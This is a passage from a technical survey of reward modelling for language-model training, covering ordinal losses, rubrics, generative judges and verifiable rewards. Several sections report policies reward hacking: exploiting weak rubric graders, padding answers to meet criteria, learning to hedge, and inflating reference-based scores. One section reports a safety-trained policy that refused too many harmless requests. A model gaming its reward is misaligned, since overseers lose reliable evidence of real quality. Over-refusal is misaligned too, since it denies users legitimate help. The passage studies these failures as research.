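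soft-label loss = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g).

This is label smoothing with a different amount of smoothing for each grade. With probabilities of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 for four grades, the loss is lowest at reward gaps of 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) generalizes this to labels drawn from any fixed set of values between 0 and 1. Ordinary labels are the special case where the set contains only 0 and 1.

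Soft labels treat the strength of a preference as the probability that someone holds it, but the two can differ. If everyone agrees that removing a typo makes an answer slightly better, the probability that someone prefers the corrected answer is 1, even if the soft label is 0.65. Fitting a probability of 1 with the Bradley–Terry model requires an unlimited gap between the two answers' rewards. A label of 0.65 may well give a more sensible reward, but it doesn't estimate how often people prefer the corrected answer.

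With all three losses, the developer has to choose the margins, weights or probabilities by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* learns them from the data by ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Let *s* be A's score minus B's. The model has thresholds t₁ < t₂ < t₃, and the chance that a labeller prefers A by at least grade *k* is

σ(s − t_k).

Reversing the signs in the same rule gives the probabilities of preferences for B, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, for example, a gap of 2 gives a 27% probability of "much better", 35% of "better", 20% of "slightly better", 11% of a tie and 8% of a preference for B. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the labeller gave. A "slightly better" label is most probable at a gap of 1, so if the gap is 2, training on that label narrows it, whereas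 the ordinary, margin and scaled losses can only widen it.

Once the model fits all the training grades, it can lower this loss indefinitely by scaling up its scores and thresholds by the same factor. A penalty on the squared thresholds prevents this.

They trained reward models from three starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two sets of human comparisons. Average scores on RewardBench were:

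| Starting model and data | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Ordinal regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

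Ordinal regression has the highest average over the six rows, 78.5% against 76.8% for the scaled loss, but a simpler loss beats it in three rows. Each of the simpler losses beats all the other simpler ones in at least one row, so the results give little basis for ranking them.

The learned thresholds have a clearer advantage when labellers don't use the scale as the developer expects. Shifting every training label by one grade left the Llama model's RewardBench average between 80.8% and 84.6%, because the thresholds moved to compensate. The thresholds also have to be learned together with the scores. When the team fitted thresholds to finished reward models, the best one predicted the grade to within one step for 49% of test pairs, compared with 72.5% for joint training.

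The paper also reports less severe errors. On RewardBench, the model trained with ordinal regression ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for the ordinary loss, and the average gap on those pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The smaller gap is hard to interpret because it is measured in raw scores. The penalty on thresholds keeps scores small, so gaps on correctly ranked pairs probably shrank too, and GRPO removes the scale of the scores anyway. The team did not train a policy, so we don't know whether the errors became less harmful.

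### Ratings against comparisons

Raters score each answer on its own. Reward models usually learn from these ratings by regression, which minimises the squared difference between the model's score and the rating. This assumes that the steps of the scale are equal and that a 3 for a cookery answer means the same as a 3 for a legal one. But it also fixes the additive constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves free for each prompt, so a developer can discard every answer below a chosen score.

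A fair comparison of ratings and preferences needs both on the same answers, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected. Annotators rated each of two answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which one they preferred and how strongly. The team did not allow ties because it wanted annotators to look harder for small differences.

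The researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even these grades were far apart, and another 22% where the average rounded to zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though much of that rise follows automatically from removing disagreements. The cleaning also removed the pairs most likely to contain two equally good answers, so the comparisons included almost no ties for the reward models to learn from.

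The team trained 70-billion-parameter Llama models on this data. In the last column below, training on comparisons started from the model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings:

| Loss | RewardBench, from the language model | RewardBench, from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4% | – |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% | – |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
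| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Ratings and comparisons worked about equally well. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so sampling error alone is about half a point, more than the difference between the best ratings model and the best comparison model in the first column. The scaled loss did better than the margin loss here, but *Beyond Binary Preferences* found the opposite for the smaller Llama model on HelpSteer2.

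Using both ratings and comparisons gave the highest score. This may be because ratings show how good both answers are, while comparisons also capture differences too small for a five-point scale. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness rating.

The choice of loss made almost no difference to policies trained with DPO. Policies trained with DPO versions of the ordinary, margin and scaled losses all scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which GPT-4-Turbo judges the responses. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered far more. Training with the best reward model raised the policy's score from 55.7 to 58.6 with PPO and to 85.0 with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method.

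### Training on attributes and comparisons together

When responses are rated on several attributes, the scores must be combined into one for reinforcement learning. ArmoRM, an open reward model described in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), is trained in two stages. Its developers first trained it to predict the attribute ratings, then used comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss to train a small gating layer that combines the attributes into one score.

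Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on both signals at once. Their network has two heads that read the same hidden state. One head gives a single score and learns from comparisons, and the other predicts the attribute ratings. The loss is the sum

−log σ(g) + squared error of the attribute predictions.

The two datasets need not contain the same prompts or answers.

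Joint training may help on unfamiliar prompts because the attribute ratings separate features that usually occur together. A reward model trained only on comparisons may use length as a proxy for quality. In joint training, the attribute head has different targets for correctness and verbosity, so the hidden state must distinguish a long correct answer from a long wrong one. The comparison head can then use this distinction when length and quality are no longer correlated, although the loss doesn't require it to.

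Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem in support of this, which states that

average attribute score ≥ c × comparison score − ε.

If ε is small and *c* is positive, a policy can't get a very high comparison score with an answer that has poor attributes. But the experiments are better evidence than the theorem, which doesn't show that ε is small. The theorem assumes that the hidden states are bounded, so both scores are bounded and a large enough ε always satisfies the inequality.

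In the main test, the researchers trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on one dataset and optimised a policy on prompts from another. They used attribute ratings only for answers that were already in the comparison data, so joint training had more labels but no new answers. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. The results differed between PPO and best-of-n:

- With ODIN, which learns separate scores for length and quality, gold reward fell during PPO but rose slightly with best-of-n.
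- With GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, gold reward rose during PPO but fell with best-of-n.
- With joint training, gold reward rose in both, even when the policy used only the comparison head.

Averaging two models trained separately, one on comparisons and one on attribute ratings, also made gold reward rise steadily. With best-of-n, however, this combination did worse than the comparison model alone because the attribute model was weak. Joint training strengthens the attribute head, raising its RewardBench score from 66.0% to 79.9% in a 7-billion-parameter model. With a gating layer, the model scored 89.0%, about the same as the 88.8% of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same attribute ratings, though the smaller model had also learned from 40,000 comparisons.

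With 7-billion-parameter reward models, even the ordinary comparison model showed no clear overoptimization on the unfamiliar prompts. Starting from a stronger model had removed the worst failure, though joint training still gave a higher gold reward.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one score

Some attributes conflict. A helpful answer does what the user asks, and a harmless one sometimes refuses. A single score can accommodate both in principle, because the reward model reads the prompt and can favour refusal only when the request is dangerous. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested whether small reward models learn to do this. They trained 54 of them from GPT-2 and SmolLM2 language models, using either the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half or both. Average accuracy on some of the tests was:

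| Correct choice | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Refuse an offensive request | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Answer a safe request that sounds dangerous | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Prefer the better chat answer (AlpacaEval, hard) | 15.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |

The specialised models had learned little more than to favour either refusals or answers. Models trained on both halves of the data fell between the two and did poorly on dangerous requests. They averaged 61% across all the harmlessness tests, against 71% for the harmlessness models, but were within a point of the helpfulness models on the helpfulness tests. Mixing the data therefore mainly worsened performance on safety.

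The paper measures the loss by retention, which is the share of test cases the mixed model got right among those that at least one specialised model got right. Retention was 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. These figures overstate the loss, since a specialised model can be right for a bad reason, such as always refusing. They are still low, because random guessing would retain half the cases on tests with two answers.

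To find the cause, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons that were most active on each kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about half of these neurons, compared with 30% for random selections. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

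The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness model and then from the harmlessness model. On harmlessness tests, the two interventions usually changed accuracy in opposite directions, which suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness compete for the same neurons. There was almost no pattern on helpfulness tests.

Larger models seem to handle the conflict much better. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model in the CARP experiments correctly ranked 89.7% of RewardBench's safety pairs, which include both requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer.

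### When equally good answers get different scores

A reward model can learn which answers are better from comparisons, grades or ratings, but it also needs to recognise when neither of two answers is better. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, Carnegie Mellon University and Meta) argues that current reward models are bad at this, and that standard benchmarks don't reveal the problem because one answer is better in nearly all their test pairs.

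GRPO makes the problem worse because its normalisation turns even tiny reward differences between equally good answers into full-sized advantages. The policy then learns whatever feature caused those differences.

The paper replaces accuracy with two measures. It assumes that answers to a prompt fall into tiers, with answers in the same tier equal in quality, and it treats two scores as tied if they differ by at most a tolerance ε.

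- **Discriminative ability** is the chance that, of two answers from different tiers, the better one scores higher by more than ε.
- **Specificity** is the chance that two answers from the same tier have scores within ε of each other. A model with low specificity is oversensitive.

One of the paper's examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The tournament has several events, so there are many right answers. Skywork V1, a popular open reward model, gave these scores to some of them and to two wrong answers:

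| Answer | Correct? | Skywork V1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes, men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes, women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes, women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes, men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes, men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

Cabal and Farah won the same final as partners, yet their scores differ by almost 4 points, and Farah scores below a player who didn't win. Discriminative ability is 83.3% and specificity is 25% with a tolerance of 3 points and women's singles champion Simona Halep included. For ArmoRM, with a tolerance suited to its smaller scale, the figures are 58.3% and 18.7%.

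The same weakness appears on a larger test. *RewardBench 2* (2025) has a "Ties" section of prompts with several right answers, but its scoring allows right answers to get different scores as long as the gap between right and wrong answers is larger. Viswanathan and colleagues rescored it with their two measures, using a tolerance of 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt. Skywork V1 separated good answers from bad ones 99.2% of the time but scored equally good answers as equal only 42.4% of the time.

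### Why a tolerance is not enough

A simple example shows how a reward model can rank perfectly and still be oversensitive. Suppose neighbouring tiers are one point apart, and each score also includes an irrelevant amount, uniformly distributed between −½ and ½. Scores from different tiers never overlap, so the ranking is perfect, but two answers in the same tier almost never get exactly the same score.

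Ignoring differences smaller than ε helps only up to a point. Two answers in the same tier differ by more than ε with probability (1 − ε)², so specificity is ε(2 − ε). When two answers are in neighbouring tiers, the better one leads by less than ε with probability ε²/2, so discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2. The average of the two measures peaks at 83% when ε = ⅔, where specificity is 89% and discriminative ability is 78%.

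A cut halfway between the tiers achieves 100% on both. It works better than a tolerance because it uses the position of the scores as well as the distance between them. However, a developer doesn't know where to cut, and real tiers overlap. If the irrelevant part of each score is normally distributed and the tiers are two standard deviations apart, the halfway cut raises specificity from zero to 73% but lowers discriminative ability from 92% to 71%. Most of that loss consists of ties. The chance of scoring the worse answer higher falls from 7.9% to 2.5%. Having more ties and fewer reversals is better for reinforcement learning, because a tie provides no training signal rather than a wrong one.

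### Reward clustering with Monte Carlo dropout

Viswanathan and colleagues find tiers by clustering the scores of each group of answers. They first use Monte Carlo dropout to estimate how uncertain each score is. Dropout randomly switches off a small share of a network's units, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on while the network scores an answer, so each run gives a slightly different score, and the spread over several runs estimates the uncertainty. In a network trained with dropout, this spread approximates epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce. Most reward models are trained without dropout, so the spread is only a rough guide here.

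The method has four steps:

1. Score every answer, then score it four more times with 2% dropout to estimate its standard deviation.
2. For each pair of answers, treat the two scores as independent normal variables and calculate the probability that they lie within a distance Δ of each other.
3. Merge answers into clusters, requiring this probability to exceed a threshold *p\** for every pair in a cluster. This rule, called complete linkage, prevents a chain of small differences from joining two distant scores.
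4. Rank the clusters by average score and use the rank, a whole number, as the reward.

For Skywork V1, the researchers set Δ to 10 points and *p\** to 0.8. Djokovic and Hsieh are 6.9 points apart. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the probability that they lie within 10 points is 0.86, so the two can share a cluster. With a standard deviation of 3, the probability falls to 0.77 and they can't.

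Greater uncertainty therefore makes the method less likely to treat two answers as equal, the opposite of what one might expect. Scores more than Δ apart can never merge when *p\** is above one half, as it was in every experiment. For closer scores, uncertainty only lowers the probability. So much of the method's effect probably comes from Δ, and two of the paper's results fit this. Using 3, 4, 8 or 12 dropout runs made almost no difference, and averaging the dropout scores without clustering did not help. The team chose Δ and *p\** separately for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts. A developer with graded comparisons could instead take Δ from the tie range that ordinal regression learns.

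On the Ties prompts, clustering had these effects:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw → clustered | Specificity, raw → clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% |

The average of the two measures rose for all four models, but the Skywork models still gave different rewards to about half of the pairs of equally good answers. The gain for Skywork V1 may be smaller than the table suggests, since the paper's appendix lists a specificity of only 43.6% for the same settings. Clustering also merges some right answers with wrong ones. The share of prompts on which Skywork V1 scored every right answer above every wrong one fell from 99.0% to 74.5%.

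### Training policies on tiers

The researchers first tested clustering on training data in which they had planted a flaw. They took prompts with instructions that a program can check and collected correct and incorrect answers, some confident and some hedged with words such as "possibly" and "maybe". In 80% or 90% of the training pairs, the correct answer beat the incorrect one. In the rest, both answers were equally correct and the hedged one won.

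With 20% hedging pairs, a policy trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged increasingly. By step 112, it used "possibly" several times in one reply to a riddle. The policy trained on clustered scores hedged less, kept its gains and had settled on a plain answer to the same riddle by step 64. Even with 10% hedging pairs, training on the raw scores eventually reduced correctness. Clipping extreme scores worked well at 10% but failed badly at 20%.

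Clustering works against the reward model's preference for hedging because that preference changes the score less than correctness does. It would not work against a trick that earned more reward than a correct answer, because the trick would get its own tier at the top. If clustering still puts equally good answers in different tiers, GRPO's normalisation gives that false difference full weight.

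The second test used the four real reward models. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, instruction-following and ordinary chat prompts, with two strengths of KL penalty and three random seeds each. They evaluated it on two mathematics benchmarks and one instruction-following benchmark, for a total of 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons and indistinguishable from the raw scores in the other 14.

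Clustering the reward model's scores produced some large gains on MATH, a set of competition problems, mostly by limiting the damage from a poor training signal. The policy scored 47.2% before any training. Training on GRM's scores with the weaker KL penalty lowered this to 39.5%, but only to 45.9% when the scores were clustered. With ArmoRM and the stronger penalty, it fell to 20.8% without clustering and 45.1% with it.

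Clustering had no clear losses, but one of its ties was a large drop. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average on MATH was 33.4% with clustering, compared with 51.6% without it, because one of the three clustered runs collapsed and answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. That run raised the standard deviation to 28.3 points, so the comparison counts as a tie. Some raw runs failed in the same way, so clustering may not have caused the collapse, but three seeds are too few to show whether it makes one more or less likely. With the weaker penalty, a drop from 50.1% to 47.8% also counts as a tie.

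All the policies were trained from one base model with one algorithm, and none of the three benchmarks measures open-ended writing, where tiers of quality are harder to define. Clustering lengthened training by about 15%. It seems worth trying with an unreliable reward model, but Skywork V2, the most recent of the four reward models, gained the least from it.

### Too few tiers, and ties as training data

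Rewards can also be too coarse. If every answer in a GRPO group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that a pass-or-fail reward gave points to only 21 of 6,000 answers. An answer that earned 92% of the available marks got the same zero as a useless one. Two graded rewards gave points to 62% of answers. Clustering adapts the number of tiers to each group, so it is less likely to give every answer the same reward, but it would still do so if Δ were too large.

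Another approach is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers, to the reward model's training data. RRM, described in the previous section, does this with answers to other prompts. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) studies which ties are most useful when training with DPO. In a small simulated task, the researchers copied the winning answer's relevant features, replaced its irrelevant ones with those of a random answer, and trained the model to treat the original and the copy as equal. Some ties increased the model's reliance on irrelevant features, so adding them at random was inefficient. Selecting 100 ties by the gap between the model's two scores gave the same accuracy as about 300 random ones.

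## Written judgements, rubrics and checkable answers as the reward

A scalar head outputs a score without an explanation, and running it again normally returns the same score. A developer who wants a more careful judgement can use a language model that writes out its judgement, split the evaluation into explicit criteria, or check the answer with a program.

### A judge that writes before it scores

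A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer. It writes a judgement in words, and a program extracts the score or the choice from the text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge built from Google's Gemma 2. It takes a prompt and one or more responses, and works as follows:

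1. It writes principles for judging answers to this particular prompt.
2. It writes a critique of the responses in the light of those principles.
3. It gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.
4. The developer repeats this several times, shuffling the responses each time, and adds up each response's scores.

With 32 repetitions, the total can be any whole number from 32 to 320, so ties are far rarer than on a ten-point scale. Because some of the written judgements are poor, the team trained a second, scalar model to predict whether a judgement picks the right response, and counted only the half of the judgements that it rated highest.

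A single sampled judgement averaged 67.9% over four benchmarks, compared with 71.0% for 32 votes and 72.8% for 32 votes with the filter. Part of that gain comes only from removing the noise of random sampling, since a single judgement written with the most likely token at every step averaged 69.9%. Without the principles, that 69.9% fell to 67.5%.

### Training the judge by reinforcement learning

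DeepSeek-GRM learns to judge through reinforcement learning, with the judge as the policy. It first trains on its own sampled judgements, after the developers discard the wrong ones and the cases it always gets right. In the main stage, it generates new judgements and receives a reward of +1 if it gives the highest score to the response labelled as best, and −1 otherwise. The critique receives no direct reward. Because the reward depends on the preference labels, a systematic labelling error affects a generative judge just as it affects a scalar one.

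In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) have the judge classify each prompt as a reasoning or chat task before it compares two answers. For a reasoning task, the judge solves the problem and checks both answers against its solution. For a chat task, it writes a weighted list of criteria, justifies them and applies them. Versions built from ordinary chat models first learned to imitate 8,700 judgements written by stronger models, then trained on a reward of +1 or −1 for the verdict.

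*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge without human labels, using 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model altered the prompt and answered the altered version, which produced a fluent but worse answer to the original prompt. For 5,000 maths problems, the rejected answer had the wrong result.

Judges that compare two answers often change their verdict when the answers swap places. The 8-billion-parameter J1 did so on 36.8% of pairs in a set with checkable answers. Rewarding only verdicts that were right in both orders lowered this to 28.7%. Another version of J1 scores one answer at a time and was rewarded when the better answer got the higher score. Order can't affect this version, but it gave both answers the same score in 9.4% of pairs. It ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly, while the best pairwise version judged 43.9% correctly in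 both orders.

### Gains and cost per judgement

Scalar scores beat written judgements on some benchmarks. The DeepSeek-GRM team trained a scalar Bradley–Terry model from the same Gemma model as their generative one, on compatible data. The scalar model did better on pairs with checkable answers (66.7% to 59.8%) and at predicting human votes (68.3% to 64.7%), but worse on the other two benchmarks. Even with 32 filtered votes, the generative model didn't catch up on the first two.

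RM-R1's advantage over scalar models depended on its size. The best 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.5% over three benchmarks, against 78.8% for the best earlier scalar model, which had 70 billion parameters. The two 7-billion-parameter versions averaged 69.2% and 73.9%, below the 77.5% of an 8-billion-parameter scalar model. Better data has since improved scalar models at least as much as writing judgements improved RM-R1. The best RM-R1 averaged 83.9% over all of RM-Bench, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored higher than that on the benchmark's hard pairs alone.

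A scalar reward model reads the prompt and response in one pass, while J1 also writes about 500 tokens to compare two responses, or 300 to 400 to score one. For a GRPO group of 16 responses, J1 writes about 5,600 tokens to score each response once, and about 180,000 with 32 votes per response. Comparing all 120 pairs takes about 60,000 tokens, or twice that if each pair is judged in both orders. Taking 32 votes raised J1's accuracy by only 0.8 points with 70 billion parameters and 1.5 points with 8 billion, so heavy voting is hard to justify inside a training loop.

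### Rubrics: who writes them, and how the marks add up

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 invent their criteria afresh for every judgement. A rubric fixes the criteria for a prompt in advance, so that every answer to it faces the same list. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, working from a reference answer. Each criterion carries a label, which the researchers converted into a weight. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks each criterion as met or not, and

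reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

Here is what a short rubric might look like for a user who takes blood-pressure medicine and asks about ibuprofen, with the paper's weights:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | Essential | 1.0 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist | Important | 0.7 |
| Names an alternative painkiller | Optional | 0.3 |
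| Avoids telling the user to stop the prescribed medicine | Pitfall | 0.9 |

An answer that meets every criterion except the essential warning earns 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. An answer that only gives the warning and avoids the pitfall earns the same score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, because a policy can make up for a missed critical point with easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit only if the answer meets every criterion in the group.

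Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted sum. In a smaller experiment with 3,500 training prompts, they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on several rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
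| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone brought most of the improvement, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2 points. The comparison favours rubrics because HealthBench grades by rubric and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a better check. There, the best rubric method achieved a relative gain of up to 7% over a judge's direct score. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", worked less well than criteria written for each prompt.

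A developer can also train a model to write the rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), rubrics from a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences led to better research reports than general human-written rubrics or rubrics written by GPT-5.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) used a similar idea at OpenAI to control how a model refuses. Human labels had caused problems with refusals. For users at risk of self-harm, for example, some annotators favoured answers that gave a US hotline number, which is no help in other countries.

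The researchers wrote short yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The researchers also wrote rules that say which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request. The reward is

total reward = helpfulness reward model's score + Σ (weight × probability).

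A small linear model learns the weights from synthetic answers, so that the total ranks those answers as the rules require. The researchers used human labels only for 518 answers, to refine the grader's instructions. Grading even such simple statements needs a capable model, as accuracy was 44% with the smallest grader and 94% with the largest.

The resulting policy scored 97.1 on a measure that combines refusing unsafe requests with answering safe ones. A policy trained with human safety labels scored 91.7, because it refused too many harmless requests, and one trained for helpfulness alone scored 95.8. The method suits this problem because OpenAI could state exactly what it wanted. The learned reward model still rated whether an answer was helpful.

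### Meeting the criteria with a worse answer

A policy trained on a rubric can exploit weaknesses in the grader or in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three frontier models then graded the same answers using the same rubrics.

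Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% without growing. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their grader, so some of their gains on HealthBench may come from the same kind of exploitation.

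The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited a point the answer only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion required. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. The two findings may be compatible. Random errors largely average out, as they do with wrong preference labels, but a policy can learn to produce the half-finished answers that a grader regularly accepts.

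A better grader doesn't make up for a rubric that omits something important. When the policy was trained with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges who compared the same answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Most criteria are met by including something, so adding material raises the policy's reward and adding errors lowers it only a little.

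*Eat Your Precision* (2026) changes the reward to discourage this. It divides the answer into small units and calculates precision, the share of units that are necessary and correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and rubric coverage. With equal weights, an answer with 90% coverage and 50% precision gets 0.64, and one with 80% coverage and 90% precision gets 0.85. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the list the policy optimises keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

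Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. It tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak, whereas the training grader's reward kept rising almost to the end. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) trains on a similar difference directly. The model with the rubric in its prompt acts as a teacher for the model without it, and no grader is needed.

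### Rewards that a program can compute

A program can score some answers without a judge, by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running code against unit tests. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run and has fewer loopholes than a learned model.

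Programs that check answers work best when a right answer has few possible forms. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trained policies with rule-based matching on questions from many subjects. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 80,000 examples, the average score on these questions fell from 26.2% to 18.0%. In mathematics, it rose from 58.2% to 63.1% and then slipped to 61.4%. Policies trained with a learned reward model kept improving in both areas. The likely reason is that a matching rule rejects right answers that are worded unexpectedly, which is rare when the answer is a number but common when it is a sentence about history.

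A check on the final answer also ignores how the policy reached it. It gives full reward to a solution with two errors that cancel out, and none to a correct argument with a slip in the last line. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in otherwise correct solutions. It also cites an experiment in which verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone.

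### The hybrid system from NeurIPS 2025

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) describes such a mixture, built at ByteDance and used to train policies of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters with PPO. Programs checked some answers, mainly code. For the rest, a generative reward model scored the policy's answer against a reference from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning equal quality. For tasks such as mathematics, the reference was a known correct answer. For tasks such as creative writing, a Bradley–Terry reward model chose the best of several samples from the fine-tuned model as the reference.

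| Reward | How long test scores improved |
|---|---|
| Program | Throughout training |
| Generative model with a known right answer | Until about step 2,800 |
| Generative model with a sampled best answer | Until about step 2,100, then fell |

Shen and colleagues conclude that programs are the most resistant to reward hacking and sampled references the least. The ranking is plausible, but they used each reward on different tasks. Performance on creative writing might have declined early under any reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reference.

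Their analysis of similar answers supports the ranking more directly. They sorted prompts by how much the wording of the policy's answers differed. When the answers were nearly identical, scores from programs still differed clearly, scores from the model given a right answer differed somewhat less, and scores from the model given a sampled answer hardly differed. Changing one digit can make a calculation wrong, and only a judge that has the correct result will reliably detect the error.

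The study also changed which prompts the policy trained on. Adding five million new prompts to the original one million had brought no improvement. On about 90% of the new prompts, the policy's answer scored above 0.5, which should have meant that it beat the reference. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the reference and had scored high because of reward hacking.

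They therefore added only the lowest-scoring 10% of new prompts to the original million, after adjusting the scores for differences between subjects. Keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results. They also trained on code first, then added mathematics, and finally the other tasks, so that the policy would learn as much as possible before the weakest reward began to mislead it.

Together, the two changes raised the larger policy's average on the harder test set from 34.0 to 35.4, with prompt selection accounting for 1.1 of the 1.4 points. The overall score from human judges rose from 64.4 to 67.6, which was statistically significant, but science and mathematics was the only one of the five categories to improve significantly. The gains are modest, but selecting prompts requires only the scores from one earlier run, and the team reused the small model's selection for the large one.

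### Grading the reasoning with a checklist

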